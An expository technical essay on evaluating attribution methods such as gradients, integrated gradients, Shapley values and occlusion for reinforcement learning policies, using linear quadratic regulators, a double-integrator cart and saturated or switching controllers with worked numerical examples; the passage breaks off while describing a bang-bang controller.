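# Checking attribution methods for reinforcement learning policies on systems whose correct controller is known

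## What an attribution claims and what could show it wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and adjusting itself to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a function from measurements to actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it pushed left at a given moment rather than right. Attribution methods address this problem by giving each measurement a number, its attribution, which is meant to express how much that measurement contributed to the action. For images, the numbers form a heat map, also called a saliency map.

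Different attribution methods often give different numbers for the same network and input, and most networks have no independent answer to check them against. For a few control problems, we can derive the correct controller mathematically, without any training, and use it to work out what an attribution should look like. That answer is a fair test of a method only if several assumptions hold, and a very simple system is enough to show most of them.

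### A cart on a line

A cart of unit mass moves on a frictionless track. Its state is x = (p, v), where p is the distance from a target point and v is the velocity, and the action u is the force on the cart. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the state from an observation, which is the partial information a policy may receive instead. The cart's policy receives both p and v, so for now the state and the observation are the same. The reward is −(p² + 2v² + u²), which penalises distance from the target, speed and force. The return is the sum of all future rewards, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. The value function V(x) is the expected return from state x under a given policy. The force changes the position and velocity that the policy receives next, so the cart and policy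 form a closed loop.

If time is continuous and future costs are not discounted, the optimal policy is u = −p − 2v, which follows from a standard matrix equation. Control engineers write such a law as u = −Kx and call K, here (1, 2), the gain. The policy's value function is V = −(2p² + 2pv + 2v²). If the cart is three metres to the right of the target and rolling back towards it at one metre per second, then p = 3 and v = −1. The position term contributes a force of 3 to the left, the velocity term contributes a braking force of 2 to the right, and the net force is −1. The value of this state is −14.

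### The main families of method

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the common methods into one notation, where f(x) is the single output being explained and xᵢ is one of its d inputs. The method that takes the least computation is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. For the cart's force, the gradient is (−1, −2), so velocity matters twice as much as position. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, gives (−3, +2), so position matters more. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the force is to each reading, while the product measures how much of the present force each reading accounts for.

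Both depend on the slope at a single point, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 has changed the output by its whole range. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a comparison input x′ to the actual input:

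IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice this takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. The attributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues call x′ the "baseline". In control work, the word usually means an existing controller that a new one has to match or beat. For example, *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) describes classical flow controllers as "natural baselines" for learned ones. The word is ambiguous in a test that involves both, so better names are "reference input" for x′ and "known controller" for a control law that someone has computed or proved independently of the trained policy.

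The attribution depends on the reference input. If the reference is the zero state, with the cart at rest on the target, integrated gradients gives (−3, +2) for the force. If the reference is a cart parked at p = 3, where the force is −3, it gives (0, +2), because only the velocity differs. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Each input receives one half when the reference is (0, 0), but the second input receives everything when the reference is (1, 0). Formal axioms do not remove all choice either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note counterexamples to the original claim that the method is unique, and offer four other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods.

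Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The inputs are the players, and c(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i

The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output when input i is added, taken over all orders of adding the inputs one at a time. Sarpong and Commey call c a value function, but the older term, characteristic function, avoids confusion with V above. The calculation requires a choice of what the output is when an input is absent. A common choice is to take the missing value from a reference input, or to average over many reference inputs. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations of c, so people approximate when there are more than about twenty inputs. Shapley values also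 satisfy completeness, but they can differ from integrated gradients. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero reference input, Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley values are one half each. They concede that a preference for either result is "somewhat subjective".

Perturbation methods, of which occlusion is the simplest, skip the averaging. They remove one input or group of inputs and record the change in output, which *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) writes as f(x) − f(x without i). These methods also need a rule for what replaces the removed inputs.

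Applied to the cart at p = 3, v = −1, with the zero state as reference input wherever a method needs one, the five formulas give:

| Method | Force (−1): position | Force (−1): velocity | Value (−14): position | Value (−14): velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | −3 | +2 | −30 | +2 |
| Integrated gradients | −3 | +2 | −15 | +1 |
| Shapley values | −3 | +2 | −15 | +1 |
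| Occlusion | −3 | +2 | −12 | +4 |

For the force, which is linear in the inputs, all the methods except the bare gradient agree. The other four don't all agree on the value function, which contains squares and a product. Gradient times input sums to −28 and occlusion to −8, and only integrated gradients and Shapley values sum to the correct total of −14. A linear controller is therefore an easy test for an attribution method and a poor way to distinguish these four.

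The table also shows that an attribution needs a stated target. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), its outcomes (the return that follows) and predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier work often conflated them. In one of their examples, two agents act alike but deserve different attributions. A vehicle at a junction reads a road sign that shows a direction and a distance, and turns right. Agent A uses only the direction and turns at random if it is missing. Agent B turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance, and turns at random if it can read neither. Both always turn right when they can see the whole sign. For the probability of turning right, agent A's Shapley values are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, while agent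 B's are 0.25 for each. So to attribute a policy's action in one state, one must know or assume what the policy would do with less information, as well as what it does in that state.

### Right about the task, right about the network, or merely convincing

"Correct" has at least three meanings when applied to an attribution. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth based on the process behind the data from ground truth based on the trained model's behaviour, and they choose the second even when the model relies on spurious correlations. For a control policy, the task ground truth is what a correct controller for the system uses. The network ground truth is what the trained network uses, whether or not a correct controller would use it, and an attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the network computes. A third meaning is plausibility, which is how convincing the attribution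 seems to the person looking at it.

Studies of game-playing agents have often relied on plausibility. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Greydanus and colleagues showed saliency videos of Atari agents to 31 students and asked how much the videos helped them. That is a reasonable way to find out whether people like a display. In a fidelity test, researchers remove the inputs that a method marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. An attribution can do well on the first test and badly on the second. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, warns of explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate", on which someone then relies to contest a decision or audit a system. It is just as easy to reject an accurate attribution because it looks implausible. *The Neglected Baseline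 in Model Interpretation* (2026) points out that human judgement may not be the best solution to a task, so a mismatch with it may come from the method or from the model.

The cart example shows how the task's ground truth can conflict with what the network computes. Suppose an engineer trains the policy on a track with heavy friction. Friction provides most of the braking there, so with a friction coefficient of 10 and the same cost, the best weight on velocity falls from 2 to about 0.2. A network trained on that track might well ignore velocity altogether and learn u = −p. The engineer then moves the policy to the frictionless track, where this law makes the cart oscillate around the target indefinitely. At p = 3, v = −1, a faithful attribution of the force to position and velocity is (−3, 0), but the correct law for the frictionless track gives (−3, +2). Anyone who scores the method against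 the correct law will conclude that it missed the effect of velocity, when it has correctly shown the policy's fault, which is that it doesn't use velocity. A method that ignored the network and always returned the correct law's attribution would get a perfect score.

Jagtap's advice on reading attributions in flow control has this problem. He takes high attribution for sensors near the shock wave that the policy should control as a sign that the policy uses the right information. If sensors in an uninformative part of the flow have high attribution, he suspects that the policy has learned to exploit an error in the simulator. He writes that a learned policy's departure from the logic of a classical controller is "either a discovery or a warning". But the attribution could also be wrong, and the policy may not have departed from that logic at all. Jagtap does acknowledge that explanations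 can be unfaithful, and he asks for tests in which engineers remove sensors and see how the control degrades.

### From a known controller to a verdict on a method

A benchmark built on a known controller relies on four assumptions to test an attribution method. The first two are that the right controller for the system is known and that the trained policy implements it. The third is that a definition of contribution turns the controller into a reference attribution, with one number per input. The fourth is that a score measures how far the method's output is from those numbers. If all four hold, a bad score is the method's fault, but any of them can fail.

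The correct controller is rarely known. According to *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), both the optimal policies and the highest achievable rewards are unknown for the usual benchmark tasks. Linear systems with quadratic costs, such as the cart, are the standard exception. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) calls them perhaps the simplest and best-studied problem in optimal control. But systems with fully worked-out solutions tend to be the least like those that people want explained.

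The assumption that the policy implements the controller has drawn the most criticism, mainly from people who work on classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they could not think of an experiment that separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) names this difficulty and illustrates it with a synthetic data set. For one cluster of points, the ground truth assigns no importance to the horizontal axis, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates the cluster along that axis. A method that describes the network correctly therefore scores worse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), on heat maps for image classifiers, goes further and calls ground truth for real-world data ill-defined,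 because a network may have learned shortcuts that no human would guess.

One way to avoid this problem is to skip training. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small networks by hand, each with a single known mechanism, and use each one like a software unit test. They found a discrepancy in how a popular library implements a method. *ShapBPT* (2026) first tests methods on a trained image classifier, then repeats the experiment with an ideal model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that it receives. For the ideal model, task and network ground truth coincide by construction, so a wrong attribution is the method's error. But the ideal model is not a neural network, so the experiment had to leave out a family of methods that need one, and Akhavan Rahnama warns that success on a transparent model does not establish success on an opaque one. For control policies,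 one can also train a network and then check how closely it follows the known controller.

The definition of contribution deserves more attention than it gets, because it can determine which method is scored as correct. Akhavan Rahnama describes two ways to derive an answer key from the same logistic regression model. One uses the weights themselves, which are identical for every input, and the other multiplies each weight by the input's present value. On the cart these keys are (−1, −2) and (−3, +2). The gradient matches the first exactly and integrated gradients from the zero state matches the second, but each method gets the sign of the second entry wrong when scored against the other key. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define their reference attribution by removing a part of the input and recording the change in output. This is the occlusion formula, so occlusion with the same removal rule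 matches it by construction. Gradient times input always assigns zero to an input of zero, even when that input matters. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0, which any sensible diagnosis depends on.

Testing an attribution on inert inputs can avoid the choice. The controller ignores an inert input, such as a thermometer reading added to the cart's two measurements, so changing it alone never changes the action. It seems safe to require an attribution of zero for such an input when absent inputs take their values from a fixed reference input, because all the formulas above then give zero. But Beechey and colleagues note that when absent inputs are estimated from the present ones, an inert input that correlates with a used one can receive a non-zero Shapley value.

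The choice of score can spoil an otherwise sound test. Some implementations of the gradient method report absolute values, and a score that compares signed numbers penalizes them for that convention. A score that compares only the ranking of the inputs avoids this problem, but on a system with two inputs and no ties, a rank correlation is either +1 or −1, so a method with a small error can get the same score as one with a large error.

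## Linear systems with quadratic costs

The optimal force law given for the cart in the previous section solves a standard problem, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Chen and Agazzi (2021), in *A Homotopic Approach to Policy Gradients for Linear Quadratic Regulators*, count LQR among the few control problems whose optimal controller has a closed form. The derivation produces a controller and a value function, and either can be used to compute reference attributions.

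### From a cost to a gain

In a linear system, the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state and the action:

ẋ = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B how the action changes it. The controller has to minimise the total cost

J = ∫₀^∞ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where Q sets the price of being away from the target and R the price of acting. The notation xᵀQx stands for a weighted sum of squares and products of the state's entries. With two entries it is Q₁₁x₁² + 2Q₁₂x₁x₂ + Q₂₂x₂². The smallest achievable cost from state x is the cost-to-go, J*(x). Since reward is negative cost, J* is the optimal policy's value function with the sign reversed. Recht describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. In a test, the experimenter knows A and B and the learning program does not, but both should arrive at the same controller.

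Tedrake (2009), in *Analytical Optimal Control with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Sufficiency Theorem*, starts from the balance of costs over a short interval. During that interval the controller pays the running cost, and the state moves to a place with a different cost-to-go. Under the best action the payment equals the drop in cost-to-go, and no other action does better:

0 = min over u of [ xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (∂J*/∂x)(Ax + Bu) ]

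This Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is hard to solve in general, but it offers a cheap way to check a guess. The guess here is J*(x) = xᵀPx, for some symmetric matrix P. The gradient of J* is then 2xᵀP, the bracket is quadratic in u, and its minimum lies where 2Ru + 2BᵀPx = 0. Therefore

u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx = −Kx

If we put this u back into the bracket, the result must be zero for every x, which requires P to satisfy the algebraic Riccati equation:

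AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

Tedrake also interprets the control law geometrically. The cost-to-go falls fastest in the direction −Px, Bᵀ keeps the part of that direction the action can influence, and R⁻¹ scales the result according to the penalty on the action.

Murray (2010), in *Optimization-Based Control*, states the conditions for this solution as a theorem. The action must be able to steer the state anywhere, every nonzero action must add to the cost, and the state must not be able to drift forever without adding to the cost. Chen and Agazzi note that zero-mean noise in the dynamics leaves the optimal controller unchanged, so a simulator with such noise has the same known controller as one without it.

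### The double integrator by hand

Take the cart again, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, and reduce the weight on velocity from 2 to 1, so that the running cost is x₁² + x₂² + u². For a unit mass the force equals the acceleration, so ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. Control engineers call this system the double integrator, because the position is the action integrated twice. If P has a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two places, the Riccati equation reduces to

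- 1 − b² = 0
- a − bc = 0
- 1 + 2b − c² = 0

The first equation allows b = 1 or b = −1, but b = −1 would make c² negative. So b = 1, c² = 3 and a = c. The negative root for c would make the cost-to-go negative, which leaves

P = [[√3, 1], [1, √3]] and K = (1, √3) ≈ (1, 1.732)

Boisgérault's *Optimal Control* solves the same problem in a few lines of Python and proves that, along the controlled path, xᵀPx falls at exactly the rate at which the running cost accumulates. The total cost from a starting state is therefore xᵀPx at that state. From x = (2, −1) it is 5√3 − 4, or about 4.660. Simulating the cart from there and adding up the running cost should give the same value.

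A "known" controller can be wrong, so it's worth checking. Murray's draft notes work through a double integrator with running cost q²x₁² + u². The matrix P in the notes is correct and implies the gain (q, √(2q)), but the printed gain is (1/q, √(2/q)). The two agree only when q = 1. Both stabilise the cart and give a damping ratio of 0.707, which the notes describe as a good compromise between speed and overshoot. A simulation that tested only stability and overshoot would therefore pass the wrong gain. With q = 4 and the cart at (2, −1), the position term is larger under the correct gain (−8 against +2.83), while the velocity term is larger under the printed gain (−0.5 against +0.71). A benchmark that used the printed gain would mark correct attributions as errors. Substituting the gain into the equations above takes a minute and reveals the mistake.

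The optimal gain also depends on the time step. Trained policies usually act at fixed intervals, so the continuous-time gain is slightly wrong for them. If the policy chooses a force ten times a second and holds it in between, the same cost weights give a gain of about (0.917, 1.636). These values are only 6 to 8 per cent lower than in continuous time, but at the state (2, −1) the two terms nearly cancel, so the force shrinks by about a quarter, from −0.268 to −0.199. Discounting future costs also changes the gain. The figures below use continuous time and no discounting.

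### Attributing the force

At x = (2, −1) the cart is two metres to the right of the target and moving left at one metre per second. The position term contributes a force of 2 to the left and the velocity term contributes 1.732 to the right, against the cart's motion, so the net force is u = −0.268.

The gradient of the force is (−1, −1.732). Gradient times input gives (−2, +1.732), as do integrated gradients and Shapley values with the zero state as reference input. The gradient therefore ranks velocity first, while the other three methods rank position first. As with the earlier cart, both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity and the other methods measure contribution. Sensitivity matters to an engineer worried about faulty sensors, because an error of 0.1 m/s in the velocity reading shifts the force by 0.173, and an error of 0.1 m in the position reading shifts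 it by 0.1.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call sensitivities local attributions and contributions global ones. Their formulas also show why the global methods agree on the cart. Each method multiplies the input by an average of the slope. Integrated gradients averages the slope while all the inputs move together, and occlusion averages it while one input alone moves from zero to its current value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT fit the same pattern. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units in proportion to what each contributed, and DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a reference input. Both replace the slope of each nonlinear unit with a ratio of output to input. For a linear function, all these averages equal the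 constant slope, so the methods give the same attributions.

The attributions still depend on the reference input. If it is (1, 0), a cart parked one metre to the right of the target, integrated gradients and Shapley values give −1 for position and +1.732 for velocity. Velocity becomes the larger contribution because the contributions now account for the difference between the force being explained, −0.268, and the force on the parked cart, −1.

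Changing an input's units changes its gradient but not its contribution, which is the gradient times the input. With position in metres, the policy's weight on position is −1, so a position of 2 metres contributes −2. In centimetres, the weight and the gradient are both −0.01, and the contribution is still −0.01 × 200 = −2. In kilometres, the gradient is −1,000, and position ranks first by gradient. When inputs have different units, their ranking by gradient therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

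Moving the origin leaves the gradient unchanged but alters contributions measured from a zero input. Suppose the sensor measures position from a post ten metres to the left of the target. The policy subtracts the ten metres internally, so its gradient is the same as before. But the zero input now describes a cart standing at the post, so the position's contribution is −12 instead of −2. Tedrake's regulator for a moving target has the same feature, since its control law depends on the target as well as on the state. A test has to fix the reference as a physical situation, such as "at rest on the target", because zero can describe different situations in different coordinates.

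This matters in practice because many training programs rescale each observation by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its standard deviation, σᵢ. An attribution tool that works on the rescaled inputs returns −Kᵢσᵢ as the gradient, which is independent of the units but depends on the data. The tool's default reference of zero then represents the average state. If the cart's average state during training was (1, 0), a user who believes the reference is a cart at rest on the target will get (−1, +1.732) and may report a bug that does not exist.

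The cost weights provide another control over the reference attribution. When Q is a multiple q of the identity matrix and R is a number r, the gain is (√(q/r), √(q/r + 2√(q/r))). Boisgérault's lecture tries three settings, and they give these contributions at (2, −1) with the zero state as reference:

| State weight q | Force weight r | Gain | Position | Velocity | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
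| 1 | 10 | (0.316, 0.856) | −0.632 | +0.856 | +0.223 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1.732) | −2 | +1.732 | −0.268 |
| 10 | 1 | (3.162, 4.040) | −6.325 | +4.040 | −2.284 |

When the cost function penalizes force heavily, the controller mostly brakes, and velocity contributes more than position. When the penalty is light, position dominates. The same state therefore has several reference attributions with different rankings, one for each policy. A method whose output did not depend on the policy could match at most one of them, so a test that varies the cost weights would detect such a method even if it passed a test with a single known controller.

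### Attributing the cost-to-go

Many reinforcement learning programs train a second network to estimate the value function, and people apply attribution methods to that network too. For the regulator, the correct value function is the quadratic xᵀPx if the policy is optimal. The attribution methods give different results on this function, as they did for the earlier cart.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, supply the vocabulary to describe how. They split a function's output into independent effects, each of which depends on one input, and interaction effects, which vanish if any of the inputs involved returns to its reference value. An attribution method is then a rule for sharing out these effects. At (2, −1), with the zero state as reference, the cost-to-go has three parts:

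- Position alone contributes √3 · 2² = 6.928.
- Velocity alone contributes √3 · 1² = 1.732.
- The interaction, 2x₁x₂, contributes −4. It is negative because the cart is already moving towards the target, which makes its distance cheaper to correct.

The parts sum to 4.660. The methods share them out as follows:

| Method | Independent effect | Interaction | Position | Velocity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
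| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | Counted once | Half to each input | 4.928 | −0.268 | 4.66 |
| Occlusion | Counted once | All of it to each input | 2.928 | −2.268 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | Counted twice | All of it to each input | 9.856 | −0.536 | 9.32 |

For a quadratic cost, gradient-times-input attributions sum to twice the cost at every state, because the slope at the state is twice the average slope along the straight line from the origin. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) identifies the method with the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion, which give a linear approximation of the function. For this cost, the omitted second-order term is as large as the cost itself.

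The plain gradient is (4.928, 0.536). Its first entry equals the position entry of integrated gradients only because x₁ is 2. The force and the velocity's share of the cost are both −0.268 because, for this system, the velocity's share is always −x₂u, and here x₂ is −1.

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution: an input should receive all of its independent effect, an interaction should go only to the inputs that take part in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three. Occlusion breaks the third, and gradient times input breaks it and also doubles the independent effects. But the principles do not require an equal split, so they do not show that the table's results for integrated gradients and Shapley values are the only correct ones. A rule that gave all of the −4 interaction to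 velocity would also satisfy them, and it would return 6.928 for position and −2.268 for velocity.

There is a case for occlusion when the question is how much the cart's motion changes the cost-to-go. When the cart is at position 2 and moving left at 1.155 m/s, the optimal force is momentarily zero and the cost-to-go is 4.619. If the cart were at rest in the same position, the cost-to-go would be 6.928. Occlusion assigns velocity the difference, −2.309. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the joint effect of position and velocity equally between them, and they assign velocity zero because its half of that effect cancels its independent effect. A benchmark designer has to choose between these definitions before scoring any method, and the regulator's mathematics does not determine which one to use.

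Attributions can also depend on how the network is built, even if the function is the same. Suppose an experimenter writes xᵀPx as a network by hand. If the network squares weighted sums of the inputs, DeepLIFT and LRP both return (4.928, −0.268), because a squaring unit's ratio of output to input is exactly its average slope from zero. If the network multiplies position by velocity directly, DeepLIFT may lose completeness, as Ancona and colleagues show with a small product of two units. They also prove that the common version of LRP equals gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are rectified linear units (which pass positive numbers and block negative ones). If such a network were trained until it closely matched the cost-to-go and its slope, its LRP attributions would sum to about twice the cost, whereas those from the squaring network sum to the cost itself.

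### Averaging over background data

Many users average Shapley values over a background data set instead of using a single reference input. For a linear policy, this is equivalent to using the data mean μ as the reference input, so the contribution of input i is −Kᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). For the cost-to-go, the contributions also depend on the spread of the data.

Let the background have covariance matrix Σ, and draw absent inputs without regard to the values of the present ones. Consider the term 2Pᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. With both inputs absent, its average is 2Pᵢⱼ(μᵢμⱼ + Σᵢⱼ). With only input i present it is 2Pᵢⱼxᵢμⱼ, and with only input j present it is 2Pᵢⱼμᵢxⱼ. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can arrive gives input i the amount Pᵢⱼ[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ + μⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ]. The squared terms follow the same pattern, and the total is

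φᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · [P(x + μ)]ᵢ − (PΣ)ᵢᵢ

These values sum to the cost-to-go at x minus its average over the background. When Σ is zero, the background is a single point and the formula reduces to integrated gradients with reference μ. Otherwise, the formula matches expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs.

Suppose the cart's background data has mean zero, unit variances and no correlation. A cart that runs for a long time under random pushes produces data of this shape, because its position and velocity end up uncorrelated with equal variances. The Shapley values at (2, −1) are then (3.196, −2.000), compared with (4.928, −0.268) for the single reference at zero. The two results differ, even though the background's mean is the zero state, because a typical cart in the background is some distance from the target. The formula subtracts the average cost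 of these background states, which is 3.464.

The result looks strangest when the cart is at rest on the target. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero assign zero to both position and velocity, while the background version assigns −1.732 to each. These values are correct under the background version's definition, because position and velocity are both better than usual and each lowers the cost by 1.732.

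The Shapley values also depend on the off-diagonal entries of Σ. With a correlation of −0.5 between position and velocity, the values at (2, −1) shift to (3.696, −1.5). Data from short runs that start at rest have a negative correlation, since a cart that starts to the right of the target moves left. So the reference attribution depends on how one collects the background data, even though this version of Shapley values ignores correlation when filling in absent inputs.

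### What the regulator can test

The linear policy is most useful for finding mistakes in code. An experimenter can write −Kx as a single-layer network that needs no training, so any difference from (−2, +1.732) comes from the attribution software or its settings. The contributions have opposite signs, so the experimenter can detect a tool that returns absolute values or has reversed the sign of the action. They also differ in size, so the experimenter can tell if the tool has swapped the inputs.

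An inert input is easy to add, for example a thermometer reading, but the choice of cost can also make one of the system's own state variables inert. If the running cost is x₂² + u², with no charge for position, the optimal gain is (0, 1). The controller brakes the cart to a stop wherever it is, so position is an inert input to the policy. This controller no longer meets Murray's conditions, because the cart can sit anywhere at no cost, but it is still optimal for this cost. The sum of position and velocity stays constant throughout each run, so an attribution method that fills in missing inputs from the others may well credit position.

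A different addition to the system tests whether a tool explains the policy or the value function. A second cart sits beside the first, with no motor and enough friction that its velocity w decays as ẇ = −w, and the running cost includes an added w². The first cart's force cannot affect w, so the gain on w is zero, but the cost-to-go has an extra term w²/2. When w = 2, the correct attribution to w is zero for the force and, with a zero reference, 2 for the cost-to-go. If a network outputs both the force and the cost-to-go, a tool that explains the wrong output will fail one of these checks.

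Testing for numerical integration errors requires the quadratic function xᵀPx, because on a linear policy integrated gradients is exact after a single step, whatever rule the software uses to approximate the integral. On xᵀPx, software that evaluates the slope at the end of each of 50 equal steps overstates every attribution by 2 per cent, giving a total of 4.753 instead of 4.660. Software that evaluates the slope at the middle of each step gets the exact answer with any number of steps.

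Shapley software that samples random orders of the inputs behaves similarly. On the linear policy, every order gives the same contributions, so one sample is enough and the policy cannot be used to test sampling error. On the cost-to-go, velocity receives −2.268 when it is added after position and +1.732 when it is added first. The average is −0.268, so a single order is off by 2 either way. After 100 random orders the standard error is 0.2, and roughly one run in ten still gives velocity the wrong sign. Sampling orders is unnecessary with only two inputs, but because the error is known, this case can be used to check whether the software converges as fast as it should. Sampling background states also introduces error, which does appear on the linear policy. With 100 background states of unit variance, the standard error is 0.1 for position and 0.173 for velocity.

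Tests on linear controllers give little guidance about which method to trust on a harder policy. Integrated gradients and occlusion give identical attributions on a linear control law with the same reference input, so if a benchmark finds that integrated gradients does better, the difference must come from the reference inputs, the software or the trained network's departure from linearity. If the gradient does worse than both, the benchmark has compared a measure of sensitivity with a standard based on contribution. Any competent implementation of the three methods should score well.

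The cost-to-go discriminates better, separating occlusion and gradient times input from the other methods, though under a definition that favours the others. It cannot separate integrated gradients from Shapley values with the same fixed reference, because the two agree on every quadratic function, for any number of inputs. They begin to differ at cubic terms such as x₁²x₂, where integrated gradients from zero gives two thirds to x₁ and Shapley values give half. Neither a regulator's policy nor its cost-to-go contains such a term. The two methods can disagree only if the control law is nonlinear, and the most common cause of this in real machines is a motor that has reached its maximum force.

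## Saturated, switching and memory-based controllers

Suppose the cart's motor can push with at most one unit of force in either direction. The simplest way to adapt the regulator is to clip it. The controller computes −x₁ − √3·x₂ as before and, if the result lies beyond ±1, applies the limit instead. This formula gives the force at every state, but it doesn't determine how much each input contributed. Take a cart four metres to the right of the target and moving left at one metre per second, so that x = (4, −1). The regulator asks for a force of −2.268 and the motor delivers −1. With the zero state as reference input where a method needs one, the attributions are:

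| Method | Position | Velocity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.764 | +0.764 | −1 |
| Shapley values | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Occlusion | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The zero gradient is an accurate measure of sensitivity here. At this speed the force stays at its limit until the cart is within 2.732 metres of the target, so a small error in either sensor doesn't change the force. Gradient times input is therefore also zero, and assigns no contribution to either reading even though the motor is running at full power.

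Integrated gradients follow the straight line from the target to the cart's state. The unclipped force grows linearly along this line and reaches the limit 44 per cent of the way. The slopes are −1 for position and −√3 for velocity up to that point and zero after it, so each input receives 44 per cent of its contribution to the unclipped force. Shapley values instead use two states in which only one input differs from the target. A cart parked at four metres gets a force of −1, and a cart passing the target at one metre per second to the left gets +1. If position is added first, position receives −1 and velocity receives nothing. If velocity is added first, velocity receives +1 and position receives −2. The averages are −1.5 for position and +0.5 for velocity.

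The two methods differ because they use different states. As *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains, Shapley values with a single reference input depend only on the function's values at the corners of the box between the reference input and the actual one, while integrated gradients depend only on the function's gradient along the box's diagonal between those two inputs.

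*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines two formal axioms that describe the disagreement but don't resolve it. Under proportionality, if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference input is zero, the attributions should be proportional to the inputs. Under demand monotonicity, if the output never falls as an input rises, that input's attribution shouldn't fall either. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality among the properties of integrated gradients and demand monotonicity among those of single-reference Shapley values.

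When the clipped cart is at four metres with velocity −1, integrated gradients divide the force in the ratio of the regulator's two terms, −4 to +1.732, as proportionality requires once the inputs are rescaled. But they break demand monotonicity, because position's leftward contribution shrinks as the cart gets farther away on the right. With velocity fixed at −1, position's attribution is −2.366 at three metres, −1.764 at four and −1.209 at ten. Its Shapley value is −1.5 at all three positions. An engineer who thinks of the limit as scaling down the regulator's output will prefer integrated gradients, while Shapley values will suit one who expects a greater distance never to count for less.

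Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen what the output is when inputs are absent, so it can't determine the correct attribution by itself. Different choices give very different results, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi call the theorem meaningless for model explanation. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) likewise argue in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* that a model has no unique set of Shapley values. A benchmark on the clipped cart therefore has to include its definition of contribution with its answer key.

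The problem remains even if the test uses only states where the motor is below its limit. At (2, −1) the force is −0.268, the same as for the unclipped regulator, and integrated gradients still give (−2, +1.732). The Shapley values change to (−1.134, +0.866), because the motor would be at its limit if either reading were replaced by zero. A tester who reused the linear answer key at this state would mark correct Shapley software as faulty.

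### Full force in one direction or the other

If the aim is to bring the cart to rest on the target as quickly as possible, and force costs nothing, the best controller always uses full force. It accelerates the cart towards the target and then brakes. From speed |x₂|, full braking takes a distance of ½x₂², so the controller should switch when the remaining distance equals the braking distance. The states where this happens form the switching curve x₁ = −½x₂|x₂|, and the control law is

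u = −sign(x₁ + ½x₂|x₂|)

From (2, −1), the cart needs half a metre to stop and has two metres left. The controller pushes it left for 0.581 seconds, until it is 1.25 metres away and moving at 1.581 m/s, and then brakes for 1.581 seconds. The formula returns zero on the curve, where the cart should be braking, so an implementation needs an extra rule there.

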